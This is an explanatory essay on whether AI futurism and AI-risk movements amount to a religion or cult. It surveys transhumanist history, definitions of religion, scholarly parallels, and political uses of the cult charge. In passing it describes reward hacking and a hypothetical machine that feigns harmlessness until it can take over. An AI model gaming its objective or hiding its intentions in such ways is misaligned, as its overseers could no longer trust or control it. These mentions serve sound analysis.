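# Is AI futurism a religion? The cult comparison and public perception of AI risk

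## Who are the technological futurists, and what do "religion" and "cult" mean?

Technological futurism is a family of movements organised around the expectation that technology will transform human life or end it. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the present limits of human intelligence. Others expect a "singularity", a point at which machines smarter than people make change too fast to foresee or steer. Still others fear that such machines will wipe out humanity. Critics have compared these movements to religions for decades, and in 2026 the word "cult" became common in political argument about AI.

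Whether "religion" or "cult" fits the technological futurists depends on which futurists are meant and how the words are defined. The movements disagree with one another, in some cases about whether the future they all expect should happen at all. Each word also has several definitions, and a group can meet one definition but not another.

### The movements before 2000

Two of the best-known histories of transhumanism were written by men who helped found it, so their accounts of its origins deserve a little caution. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, begins with the Epic of Gilgamesh, whose king seeks a herb against death, but places the movement's real roots in the Enlightenment and its trust in science and critical reason. Max More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* also traces the movement to Enlightenment humanism and treats the alchemists,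 who sought the Elixir of Life, as distant forerunners. The academic website Critical Posthumanism lists odder ancestors, including the Victorian writer Winwood Reade, who imagined a godlike posthuman being ruling the universe, and the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who inspired Russian Cosmism.

The ideas took a recognisably modern form in Britain in the 1920s. In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus*, a bestselling essay which predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and cleverer, and that babies would grow in artificial wombs. Haldane expected the public to see each such invention as a perversion at first. A year later the philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus* that new technology would mainly help people to hurt one another unless they also became kinder. In 1929 J. D. Bernal added space colonies and bionic implants to the predictions.

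The biologist Julian Huxley wrote that humanity could transcend itself as a whole and that "we need a name for this new belief", and he suggested "transhumanism". Bostrom finds the passage in a 1927 book, *Religion Without Revelation*. More, like most other writers, dates the word to 1957, and Critical Posthumanism notes that the coinage is contested. The shared name may be a coincidence, because More, who gave the word its present sense in a 1990 essay, reports that Huxley's use came to light only years later. That would weaken attempts to trace transhumanism back to religion through Huxley.

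In 1962 Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* proposed cryonics, the storage of people's bodies in liquid nitrogen after death in the hope of reviving them later. Ettinger reasoned that chemical activity stops at a low enough temperature and that medicine keeps improving, so a frozen body could wait until doctors were able to repair both the damage from freezing and the original cause of death. Few people signed up. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, which damaged the practice's reputation, but two others from the 1970s, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, kept operating.

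Enthusiasts for life extension, cryonics and space travel mostly kept to their own clubs until the Extropians brought them together. More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The Extropians' principles were perpetual progress, self-transformation and rational thinking in place of dogma. The principles were also strongly libertarian at first, though More later toned this down. A reporter for The Observer (1995) met a group of Extropians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California. They were programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians, devoted to boundless growth and to moving "up to the stars". Many more people first came across transhumanist ideas on the institute's email list.

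Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Bostrom recalls that they wanted a more academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The cult charge is therefore much older than the present AI boom, and insiders took it seriously enough to try to avoid it. The association, which renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, included people from across the political spectrum, some of whom wanted governments to regulate enhancement and make sure everyone could have it.

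### From the singularity to AI safety

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument behind the singularity in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. According to Bostrom, some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others expected that AI would probably never bring very sudden change.

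"Singularitarian" at first meant a person who believed in the idea of the singularity. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, narrowed it to someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. The singularity had to be a natural event caused by technology rather than magic, and it had to be for everyone, not just whoever reached it first. Yudkowsky wrote that these principles were not articles of faith and that a person could reject most of them and still be a Singularitarian. Yet one of them, "Apotheosis", offers the prospect of endless growth and life for every human being, though Yudkowsky cautioned that superintelligences (AIs far beyond the best human minds at almost every intellectual task) might have no fondness for people and break them up for their atoms.

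Both sides of the argument about religion can find something to quote there, but neither should rely on it heavily, since Yudkowsky now considers everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* explains that the label once referred in particular to the movement around Yudkowsky's institute, but that later users, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), dropped the specific principles.

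Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, hoping to bring about superintelligence sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and he turned to working out how to build a friendly one. By 2024 the institute had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default.

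The rationalists are the community that grew around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. They study probability and the common errors of human judgement, aiming to hold true beliefs and act effectively on them. Many think AI is the most important problem there is. About two-thirds of the LessWrong users who volunteered for a 2023 community survey described themselves as atheist and not spiritual.

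Effective altruism (EA) has its roots in charitable giving. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we ought to ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, we ought also to give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. Two financial professionals launched GiveWell in 2007 to analyse how much good charities do, and in 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. An October 2026 primer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists the movement's three big causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. AI falls under the third, so an effective altruist who gives only to poverty charities may have no opinion about superintelligence. Catastrophic risk became more prominent in the movement with longtermism, the view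 that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions now. According to the same primer, many in the Trump administration think EA feeds exaggerated fears about AI.

AI safety is a research field as well as a circle of people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and says EA has heavily influenced it. Researchers then turned the philosophical worry into technical problems, such as "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. But the technical problems also arise in today's systems, and an engineer can work on them without sharing Yudkowsky's expectations.

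Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. *PRISM* (2025) describes them as believing that the benefits far outweigh the risks and that threats to human existence are negligible or can be solved by more innovation. They also have little interest in "transcendence", according to this profile. The profile is a composite, and real accelerationists may well hold more unusual views. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) places accelerationism and LessWrong in a network of related communities that are preoccupied with the prospect of rapidly growing machine intelligence.

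The groups' memberships partly overlap. In the 2023 survey, 28 per cent of LessWrong users counted themselves effective altruists, 35 per cent answered "sorta" and 37 per cent said no. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group most of these movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which *Whose Safety?* (2026) expands as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The AI-centred groups agree on the size of the coming change but differ on whether it will be good and whether to speed it up. On those questions, Yudkowsky's views in 2000 were closer to those of today's accelerationists than to his own current views.

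### What counts as a religion

Scholars of religion have never agreed on what the word "religion" covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* distinguishes definitions based on content from those based on function, and also describes an approach that requires no single defining feature.

A definition by content identifies religions by what their members believe in. In 1871, the anthropologist Edward Tylor set the minimum as belief in spiritual beings. That excludes forms of Buddhism without gods, so later writers broadened the definition. William James spoke of an "unseen order" to which people should adjust themselves, and Clifford Geertz of a general order of existence. These broader definitions cover belief in karma or the Dao as well as in Allah. They still require a special kind of reality, which scholars variously call supernatural, transcendent or "superempirical".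 Something superempirical is neither observable nor the product of anything observable.

Functional definitions count any belief system that provides meaning, belonging and moral order as a religion, with or without gods. Émile Durkheim defined religion as any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community. Paul Tillich defined it as whatever dominant concern organises a person's values.

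The family-resemblance approach takes its name from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that games share no single essential feature, only overlapping similarities. The encyclopedia illustrates it with five traits: belief in superempirical beings or powers, ethical norms, worship rituals, participation that people believe will benefit them, and a sense of being a distinct community. A way of life with all five is a textbook religion, one with three is a borderline case, and one with two is at most a "quasi-religion".

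The same facts about Marxism make it a religion on some definitions and not on others. It has no spirits, so it is not a religion on Tylor's definition. A Marxist party can bind its members into a moral community and give order to their whole lives, so it is one on Durkheim's or Tillich's, and a great many scholars have called it one. On the five-trait list, Marxism has between two and four traits. It has ethical norms and a sense of community, but it is debatable whether parades and portraits of Lenin amount to worship and whether it promises a benefit for taking part. A stricter version of the list requires belief in the superempirical, which excludes Marxism.

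Functional definitions of religion have the drawback of being very broad. If religion is whatever gives people orientation or holds a group together, then every society has it, and so, probably, do every serious political movement and some groups of football fans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this universality is a product of the definition, not a discovery. No one can refute a definition that a scholar stipulates, so one can only ask whether it is useful for the purpose at hand.

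Some of the dispute over whether transhumanism is a religion therefore seems to be about what the word means. More has held since 1990 that transhumanism can fulfil some of the functions of a religion without a higher power, supernatural entity or faith. Critics who call it a religion because it gives people purpose and company are making a point he already accepts. A claim that its beliefs are religious in content would challenge his view, but it is harder to support, because a superintelligence that engineers build in a data centre would be a physical object, however powerful. The closest to an exception is a line of thought from the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to the physicist Frank Tipler, in which cosmic history moves towards a final, all-embracing mind, but Bostrom says it never caught on among transhumanists. Some transhumanists are openly religious, with Mormons prominent among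 them, but More says most identify with no religion. He cites a 2005 pilot study in which people with stronger religious attitudes were less likely to accept transhumanist ideas.

### What counts as a cult

"Cult" once just meant worship. Christian catechisms in Martin Luther's day divided religious life into the creed people believed, the cult they offered and the code they followed.

Sociologists later used "cult" for small groups with novel beliefs at some distance from the surrounding culture. Because the word had become a term of abuse, most scholars now prefer "new religious movement". Amarnath Amarasingam, a scholar of religion, gives a fairly typical list of characteristics: such groups are small and individualistic, offer ecstatic experience, stand apart from the mainstream, claim esoteric knowledge and centre on a charismatic leader. A group can have all of these characteristics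 without being harmful.

In everyday speech, "cult" is an insult. It suggests gullible followers, a manipulative leader and a ridiculous creed, and people apply it to diets, companies and political opponents without much thought about which of these they mean. This is the sense of the "cultishness" that Bostrom wanted to leave behind.

Clinicians and former members use a third concept, the high-control group, which governs its members' relationships, money, information and thinking to a harmful degree. The group's beliefs hardly matter. The useful questions are whether members can leave and keep their home, income and friends, whether they may read what critics write, and who decides how they spend their wages. A sales organisation or a therapy circle can be a high-control group without any religious beliefs. The concept applies to people who live or work under a common authority, so it suits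 a shared house or a single organisation much better than a broad movement like effective altruism, where one part may be controlling and the rest not.

### Four different claims

Someone who calls AI futurism a religion or a cult may mean any of four things.

1. Futurist ideas descend from religious ones. This is a claim about history, and it stands or falls on who read and borrowed from whom. Huxley's "new belief" speaks for it. More's report that he used the word without knowing of Huxley weakens that particular link.
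2. Futurist ideas resemble religious ones, wherever they came from. "Apotheosis" looks a good deal like heaven. Two ideas can be alike without a common ancestor, and, as with Marxism, how much the likeness amounts to depends on the definition in use.
3. The groups behave like cults. Evidence for this has to come from how people in a given group treat one another, and it can be strong for one household and absent for the movement around it.
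4. People hold the beliefs without good reason, out of faith, loyalty or wishful thinking. To judge this one has to look at the arguments. Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines has premises, and they are true or false whoever repeats them.

The religious comparison usually consists of the claims about descent and resemblance. The cult charge tends to combine the claim about conduct with the claim about reasons, as if a group's bad behaviour showed that its members were wrong about the world. But a belief about AI can be well founded or baseless whether it is held by a high-control group or by pleasant, independent people with no leader.

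## What parallels do scholars draw between futurism and religion?

Scholars who compare technological futurism with religion mostly argue that futurist ideas resemble religious ones or descend from them. Their best evidence comes from a handful of popular books about robots and immortality, nearly all published between 1988 and 2005. The argument is weaker when applied to futurist movements more broadly, and weakest when applied to people who fear AI.

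### Apocalypse in Moravec and Kurzweil

The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the ancient texts, he found believers who feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly one to replace it, and expect purified bodies fit to live there. He argued that all three elements recur in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, where they carry the authority of science.

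In texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, good people suffer because evil forces have the upper hand. Moravec and Kurzweil instead complain about the limits of the human body: people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades in which to think. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) cites a passage from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) that calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death. The passage supports Geraci's view that these writers value the mind and regard the body as a hindrance to it.

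Cyberspace takes the place of heaven. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec imagines machines spreading through the universe and leaving behind "a subtler world", with less action and more thought. Kurzweil describes the same process as the universe waking up, as "dumb" matter turns into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Moravec's future also has two stages, like the one in Revelation. People first live easily on Earth while robots do the work, and then biological life ends. In Revelation, the thousand-year reign of Christ is followed by the New Jerusalem.

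The new bodies come from "uploading", copying the pattern of a person's brain into a computer and running it as software. St Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise imperishable, and an uploaded mind would be hard to destroy because it could make copies of itself. It would need a robot body at first, and later perhaps none. In a virtual environment, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". Both futurists also expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. They reason that a person is a pattern and that a good enough replica is the same person. Kurzweil has speculated in an interview about resurrecting his father this way.

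Geraci also finds a parallel in how the change comes about. The ancient writers thought God had fixed the course of history. Kurzweil relies on a "law of accelerating returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture improve exponentially. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis suggests that the laws of physics may make superintelligent machines inevitable.

The parallel is inexact in several places, some of which Geraci points out himself. Kevin Warwick, whom he counts among the Apocalyptic AI authors, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. David Levy does not say clearly whether people will upload their minds at all. Almost all of these authors reject the Jewish and Christian God. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci also notes that Moravec and Kurzweil cite technical achievements as evidence for their forecasts, which Revelation does not do.

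A larger difference concerns justice. The ancient apocalypses were written for people who felt oppressed, and they promise that God will overthrow the oppressors and vindicate the righteous. Kurzweil's story has no oppressors, and the problems to overcome are slow neurons and failing organs. The treatment of the body also differs, since Paul's dead receive better bodies while Moravec's minds eventually have none. Oliver Krüger, another scholar of religion, raised a related objection in *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* (2005). Some critics had called uploading a revival of Gnosticism, an ancient current of thought which held that a lesser god had made the material world badly. Krüger replied that writers like Moravec judge the body by its efficiency, much as an engineer judges a machine, and that this attitude owes more to modern ideas of progress and utility than to an ancient horror of matter.

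Geraci calls all this religion using a definition from the historian David Chidester, who sees religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Geraci places the Apocalyptic AI strand of transhumanism among what Chidester calls "authentic fakes", practices that are fraudulent but still serve a real religious purpose by giving people transcendence, meaning and community. Chidester's definition of religion is broad enough to include much of philosophy and science fiction. Still, the comparison is easier to make with Kurzweil than with most futurists. He calls his project a "spiritual quest", writes of the need for a new religion, and included a joke picture of himself as an end-times street prophet in *The Singularity Is Near*.

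Geraci does not extend the claim to robotics as a whole. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's predictions before.

### Where the ideas came from

The historian David Noble made the broadest case that technological hopes descend from Christianity in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that medieval Christians came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in the Fall, and that this hope passed from monks to early modern scientists, and then to the people who built rockets, thinking machines and genetic engineering. His evidence was what these people wrote about their own aims. He hardly needs a special definition of religion for the earlier part of this history, because most of the people in it were Christians. The later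 links are more doubtful, since atheists in a modern laboratory may not share a thirteenth-century friar's motive, even if they work in the same tradition. Geraci's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity* similarly traces the salvation that technology promises to the apocalyptic theology of medieval Europe.

The American essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn recounts in *Ghost in the Cloud* (2017) that she studied at a Bible college, lost her faith, and then became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. She only later noticed that the book contained much of what she had given up, including the resurrection of the dead, a new body, and the idea that history moves towards a goal. She also found that the word "transhuman" appears in an 1814 English translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes the change Dante undergoes as he rises towards heaven. Her story is good evidence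 that futurism can satisfy the same longings as religion, at least for one reader, so it fits a definition of religion by function. It is weaker evidence that futurism descends from religion, because nobody has shown that Max More or Kurzweil took anything from a translation of Dante.

Nikolai Fedorov is a much better case of a religious thinker whose ideas passed to futurists. He was an Orthodox Christian who thought that humanity's common task was to raise the dead by scientific means and to govern the universe. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, reports that he inspired several leading scientists of the Russian space programme, and that the Russian Transhumanist Association adopted his view in its founding declaration of 2003. She also allows that Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology, so Fedorov's influence on Californian transhumanists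 is much less clear than his influence on Russian ones.

Teilhard de Chardin thought cosmic history would end in a final mind, which he called the "Omega Point" and understood as a union with God. Julian Huxley knew him and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his best-known book. The futurist John Smart compares Teilhard's idea with his own "global brain", a network that joins all people and machines into one intelligence. By Bostrom's account, though, these connections involve a minority of transhumanists.

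Geraci also draws a comparison with Japan. If religion shapes what people hope for from machines, people with a different religious background should hope for different things. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. Shinto priests performed rituals when Japanese factories installed their early industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci thinks this background helps to explain why the Japanese welcome robots into public life, while American writers dream of escaping into them. The idea is attractive but thinly supported, since the two countries differ in much besides religion, and Geraci himself calls the work on Japan tentative. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds from a study of ancient Christianity. The resemblance became visible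 only after the books existed, when a scholar could choose which features of Christianity to compare them with.

The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, traces the movement to both secular and religious sources. The secular ones include Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin, who all thought that reason might one day conquer death as well as oppression. In *D'Alembert's Dream* (1769), Denis Diderot speculated about machines with minds and brains that could be taken apart and later reassembled. A century and a half earlier, Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* had described a scientific elite working to prolong life and slow ageing. Hughes finds the religious roots in older millennial hopes for a perfected world on Earth, which he thinks Enlightenment writers took over and proposed to realise through science.

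But those hopes are not specifically Christian either. Gilgamesh sought immortality long before Christianity, and a Buddhist scripture foretells a righteous kingdom in which people live for 80,000 years. People nearly everywhere seem to have wanted longer lives in a fairer world, so two groups may well imagine similar futures without one copying the other. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, adds that revolutionary socialism and fascism had the same millennial impulse and claimed to base it on science, the people or the state. A reader can therefore accept that Kurzweil is a millennialist and still deny that he is religious.

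### A secular faith?

Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, goes further than Geraci and argues that transhumanism as a whole is a "secularist faith" that adopts religious themes and goals but treats technology as the means of salvation. She starts from a list of traits that scholars commonly find in religions: supernatural beings, a distinction between sacred and profane, rituals, a moral code, religious feelings, prayer, and a worldview with a matching way of life and social group.

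She then names what transhumanism shares with traditional religions, but most of these features are not on that list. Transhumanists pursue perfection, want to end poverty and sickness, see history as progress, care about transcendence and expect a final transformation. Many socialists and liberals would say they share at least the first three. About ritual, she writes only that transhumanism will eventually develop its own. She concludes that transhumanism functions as a religion for its adherents because it has authoritative texts and leaders, offers meaning and a moral vision, and seeks recruits.

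Her own evidence also suggests a narrower conclusion. She distinguishes transhumanists who want to enhance people now, with drugs, gene therapy and implants, from those who look forward to immortality in cyberspace. Only the cyberspace strand is full of religious themes, and she calls the other "straightforwardly secular". If so, "secularist faith" describes Kurzweil's readers fairly well but is a poor description of someone who simply wants a treatment for ageing.

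She also counts transhumanism as a new religious movement, following Amarnath Amarasingam, who found charismatic leaders, authoritative texts, mystique and a fairly complete vision of salvation in futurology. She thinks Kurzweil cultivates a following much as a guru does. AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious thinkers into debates about AI, sees important differences. Transhumanists side with mainstream science and meet through loose networks, conferences and think tanks. They have few if any communes and no central authority comparable to the leaders of the Unification Church or the Peoples Temple, although some smaller groups within the movement may qualify. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Márk Horváth and Ádám Lovász (2026) point out that new religious movements are supposed to be small and to guard esoteric knowledge, yet Tirosh-Samuelson approvingly quotes Geraci's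 description of Apocalyptic AI as a "technoreligion for the masses".

The *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), which Bostrom wrote for the World Transhumanist Association, had replied to the general charge years earlier. It concedes, much as More does, that transhumanism may serve a few of the functions of religion, such as giving people a sense of direction and purpose. But it denies that transhumanism is a religion, because transhumanists want to reach their goals in this world through science and human effort, without supernatural help. It lists very long life, unfading bliss and godlike intelligence as prospects that used to belong to religion and that transhumanists now discuss as possible engineering achievements.

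Tirosh-Samuelson could accept most of this. She thinks transhumanism's function is enough to make it a faith, whereas Bostrom thinks it isn't one because it has no supernatural element. The philosopher Boris Rähme sides with Bostrom on this point and prefers to call transhumanism an ideology. He separates "moderate" transhumanists, who want to extend existing medicine, from "profuse" ones, who speculate about hypothetical technologies and their effects on hypothetical people. In 2006, however, Gregory Jordan urged his fellow transhumanists to make transhumanism a religion, provided that it had no dogmas.

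### Religious experience and ritual

Horváth and Lovász complain that this debate is about doctrines and functions, and that hardly anyone has asked what transhumanists feel. They turn to William James, who in 1902 defined religion as the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals in relation to whatever they consider divine. James thought mystical states were the core of religion. He described them as brief states that are hard to put into words, seem to bring insight, and come over a person as if from outside.

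One of their examples is Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), in which an imaginary posthuman tells present-day readers that its feelings are as far beyond human feelings as its thoughts are beyond human thoughts. This resembles a mystic's claim that an experience cannot be put into words, but it is a literary device describing an experience nobody has yet had.

Horváth and Lovász's other main evidence comes from Mormon transhumanists, whom the anthropologist Jon Bialecki studied. The Mormon church teaches that people can progress towards godhood, which gives its members a theological reason to like transhumanism. One Mormon transhumanist recalled an emergency during childbirth, when she lay naked and attached to machines that kept her and her son alive, and felt gratitude and a growing fondness for the machines. Horváth and Lovász see the hallmarks of Jamesian experience here. Some of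 them fit, since she was passive and the episode was short, but she seems to have had little trouble putting it into words, and many patients are grateful to a machine without thinking it divine. The larger problem is that she already belonged to a religion, so her story shows only that a religious person can have a religious experience that involves technology. To show that transhumanism itself produces such experiences, researchers would have to find them among the atheists who make up much of the movement, and Horváth and Lovász call for more research among transhumanists. They conclude that transhumanism can function as a religion insofar as it gives people experiences of something beyond the human.

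Scholars also discuss virtual reality, brain implants and psychedelic drugs, which might one day induce mystical states on demand. William James took nitrous oxide and believed he had learned something about consciousness from it, so he probably would not have dismissed an experience because its cause was artificial. But a drug does not become a religion by inducing a vision, and presumably neither does a virtual reality headset.

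Greg Epstein, who trained as a secular humanist clergyman and serves as a chaplain to non-religious students at Harvard and MIT, looks at what people do. He argues in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that the fixation on AI has produced digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation. He recalls that his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, liked to say that there was no God but that he had never said there would not be one in the future. In his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024), Epstein extends the comparison to technology in general and likens constantly checking a phone to prayer. His method of collecting traits is closest to the family-resemblance approach to religion.

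The phones are his weakest evidence about futurism, because billions of people check them all day without having any opinion about superintelligence. The threat of damnation is more interesting. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. This resembles hell, and forum members compared the idea with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. Yet Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea on the forum. Roko's argument is therefore good evidence that people steeped in futurist ideas can reinvent hell, but not that rationalists as a group believe in it.

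### The TESCREAL thesis

Other critics focus more on politics than on theology. Syed Mustafa Ali, in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, criticises Geraci's account for leaving out the history of race and colonialism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat the seven movements in their acronym, from transhumanism to longtermism, as one family. They argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, share many members and funders, and together supply the reasons for the race to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do whatever a human mind can.

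Religion is a secondary theme for Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who rely more on tracing the history of futurist ideas than on defining religion. They see a resemblance to religion in what futurism promises, a future of abundance and near-immortality among the stars, which AI will either deliver or destroy. Torres, a former longtermist, had already called longtermism a quasi-religious worldview in 2021.

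Parts of the genealogy are sound. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society and wrote *Religion Without Revelation*, and Bostrom has written for transhumanists, longtermists and people worried about AI. The problem is treating the bundle as a single thing. Hughes and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the acronym lumps together philosophies that disagree and leaves out left-wing futurists. Hughes also points out that nearly all transhumanists today insist on reproductive freedom, whereas the eugenicists wanted the state or the community to direct who had children.

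The LessWrong survey partly supports the critics. Rationalists and effective altruists only partly overlap, so evidence about one group is weak evidence about the other. Shared origins do not establish shared beliefs either. Methodists and Mormons both descend from Protestant Christianity, but a Mormon's beliefs about the afterlife are a poor guide to a Methodist's. The thesis works best as an account of who has influenced whom. To show that all seven movements share a religious outlook, it would need evidence about each of them, which would be hard to find for effective altruists who give to malaria charities.

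### Do the parallels fit people who fear AI?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hopeful predictions, such as Kurzweil's promise to readers that they may live forever. Geraci's three elements fit people who warn about AI much less well. Yudkowsky, for example, tells readers that they and their children will probably die. Someone who campaigns to keep the present world going is not obviously alienated from it, and human extinction brings neither a heavenly kingdom nor new bodies. The everyday use of "apocalypse" for any great disaster hides this difference, because in the ancient texts the disaster leads to something better.

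Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) tries to fit the people often called AI "doomers" into a six-stage pattern common in stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by some higher power, and a utopia. The middle stages fit quite well, with mass unemployment and social upheaval as the trials and a superintelligence that does not share human values as the threat to survival. Thelot also compares the Antichrist to a machine that pretends to be harmless until it is strong enough to take over.

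Thelot's story begins with a prophecy that AI will free people from their mortal bodies and ends with a digital utopia where they live forever. Both ideas come from AI optimists, not from the people who warn about AI. Thelot combines the two camps into one story in which paradise requires a catastrophe, but hardly anyone who warns about AI believes that. They think any good future depends on avoiding a catastrophe.

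The rescuer parallel fit better in 2008 than it does now. That year, Hughes classed Yudkowsky's institute as a "messianic" kind of singularitarianism, in which a small band of programmers would build a benevolent superintelligence to protect humanity from the dangerous kind. That was a fair description of what the institute then hoped to do, and "Apotheosis" was still fairly recent. The institute now wants governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence, which is an ordinary political goal and gives the programmers no special part in saving the world.

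Some people who fear AI also hope for a kind of paradise. Many longtermists care about extinction largely because it would prevent a vast and happy future, and Bostrom has written about both. The religious parallel has some force for them because they think everything depends on whether humanity survives one great transition. It is much weaker for an engineer who works on reward hacking because faulty systems harm people today. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a paper on a forum for effective altruists, suggests that implicit religious narratives led Toby Ord to overestimate the danger from AI relative to climate change. Whether such narratives can distort a forecast is a separate question from whether futurism resembles religion.

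If warnings about AI have a biblical model, the Book of Jonah is probably closer than Revelation. Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, they mend their ways, and God spares them. People who want to halt AI development also think the outcome depends on what their listeners do, whereas in the apocalypses God has already settled it. The parallel is weak, however, because it applies equally to an official who warns that a dam will burst unless the town repairs it.

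The apocalypses also divide people into the saved and the lost, and some futurist hopes do the same. Moravec warned that those who "dally too long on slow Earth" might be eaten by faster minds, and Thelot asks who, apart from the rich, could afford to upload. People who expect superintelligence to cause extinction, however, think it would kill everyone, including those who predicted it.

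## Who calls AI movements cults, and against whom is the charge used?

For years people mostly called the singularity a cult to make fun of it. The standing joke was "the rapture of the nerds", after the evangelical belief that Christ will sweep the faithful up to heaven, and in 2012 Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross made it the title of a comic novel. The science writer John Horgan, in *The Singularity Cult*, recalls debating Ray Kurzweil in front of hundreds of "true believers". He reminded them how little progress science had made against cancer and schizophrenia, and said he had once turned into a godlike cosmic computer on a drug trip and had not enjoyed it, and they laughed. Looking back 17 years later, Horgan says he had thought of the singularity as a harmless cult for techies.

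The joke turned into a political argument in 2023, once governments had begun to listen to warnings about AI.

### Andreessen, LeCun and Chollet

At the end of May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the threat from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A week later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) replied in *Why AI Will Save the World* that "AI risk" had become a cult. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

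Andreessen first argued that a computer program is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone, and that people who fear otherwise cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong. He then questioned their motives, claiming that some AI developers used confessions to boast about the power of their inventions, that some researchers made a living from fear, and that many of the people with the most extreme views belonged to an apocalypse cult. As evidence of the cult, he cited California's long history of cults, from the Peoples Temple to Heaven's Gate. He also quoted an encyclopedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserted references to AI into it.

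Andreessen's insertions do not fit the definition very well. In the original, a disaster gives way to a purified world where believers are rewarded. In his version, the purified world is one with bans on AI, which sounds much like the world of a few years earlier, and the reward is that other people admit the believers were right. Nearly any campaign against a danger would fit the definition if it were read this way. He also links to a former insider's account of life around Yudkowsky's institute, but he does not discuss how anyone there behaved, so his charge is about beliefs and motives.

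Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated Andreessen's essay, complained that calling people a cult does not answer whether AI will kill everyone. Jacobs sees no plausible way it could, so he was not defending the people Andreessen attacked. His complaint was a little unfair, because the essay's claim that programs have no goals is an answer, whether or not it is right. Andreessen also had money at stake. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* (2023) noted that his firm was investing heavily in AI start-ups, and he wanted AI companies to be free to build as fast as they could.

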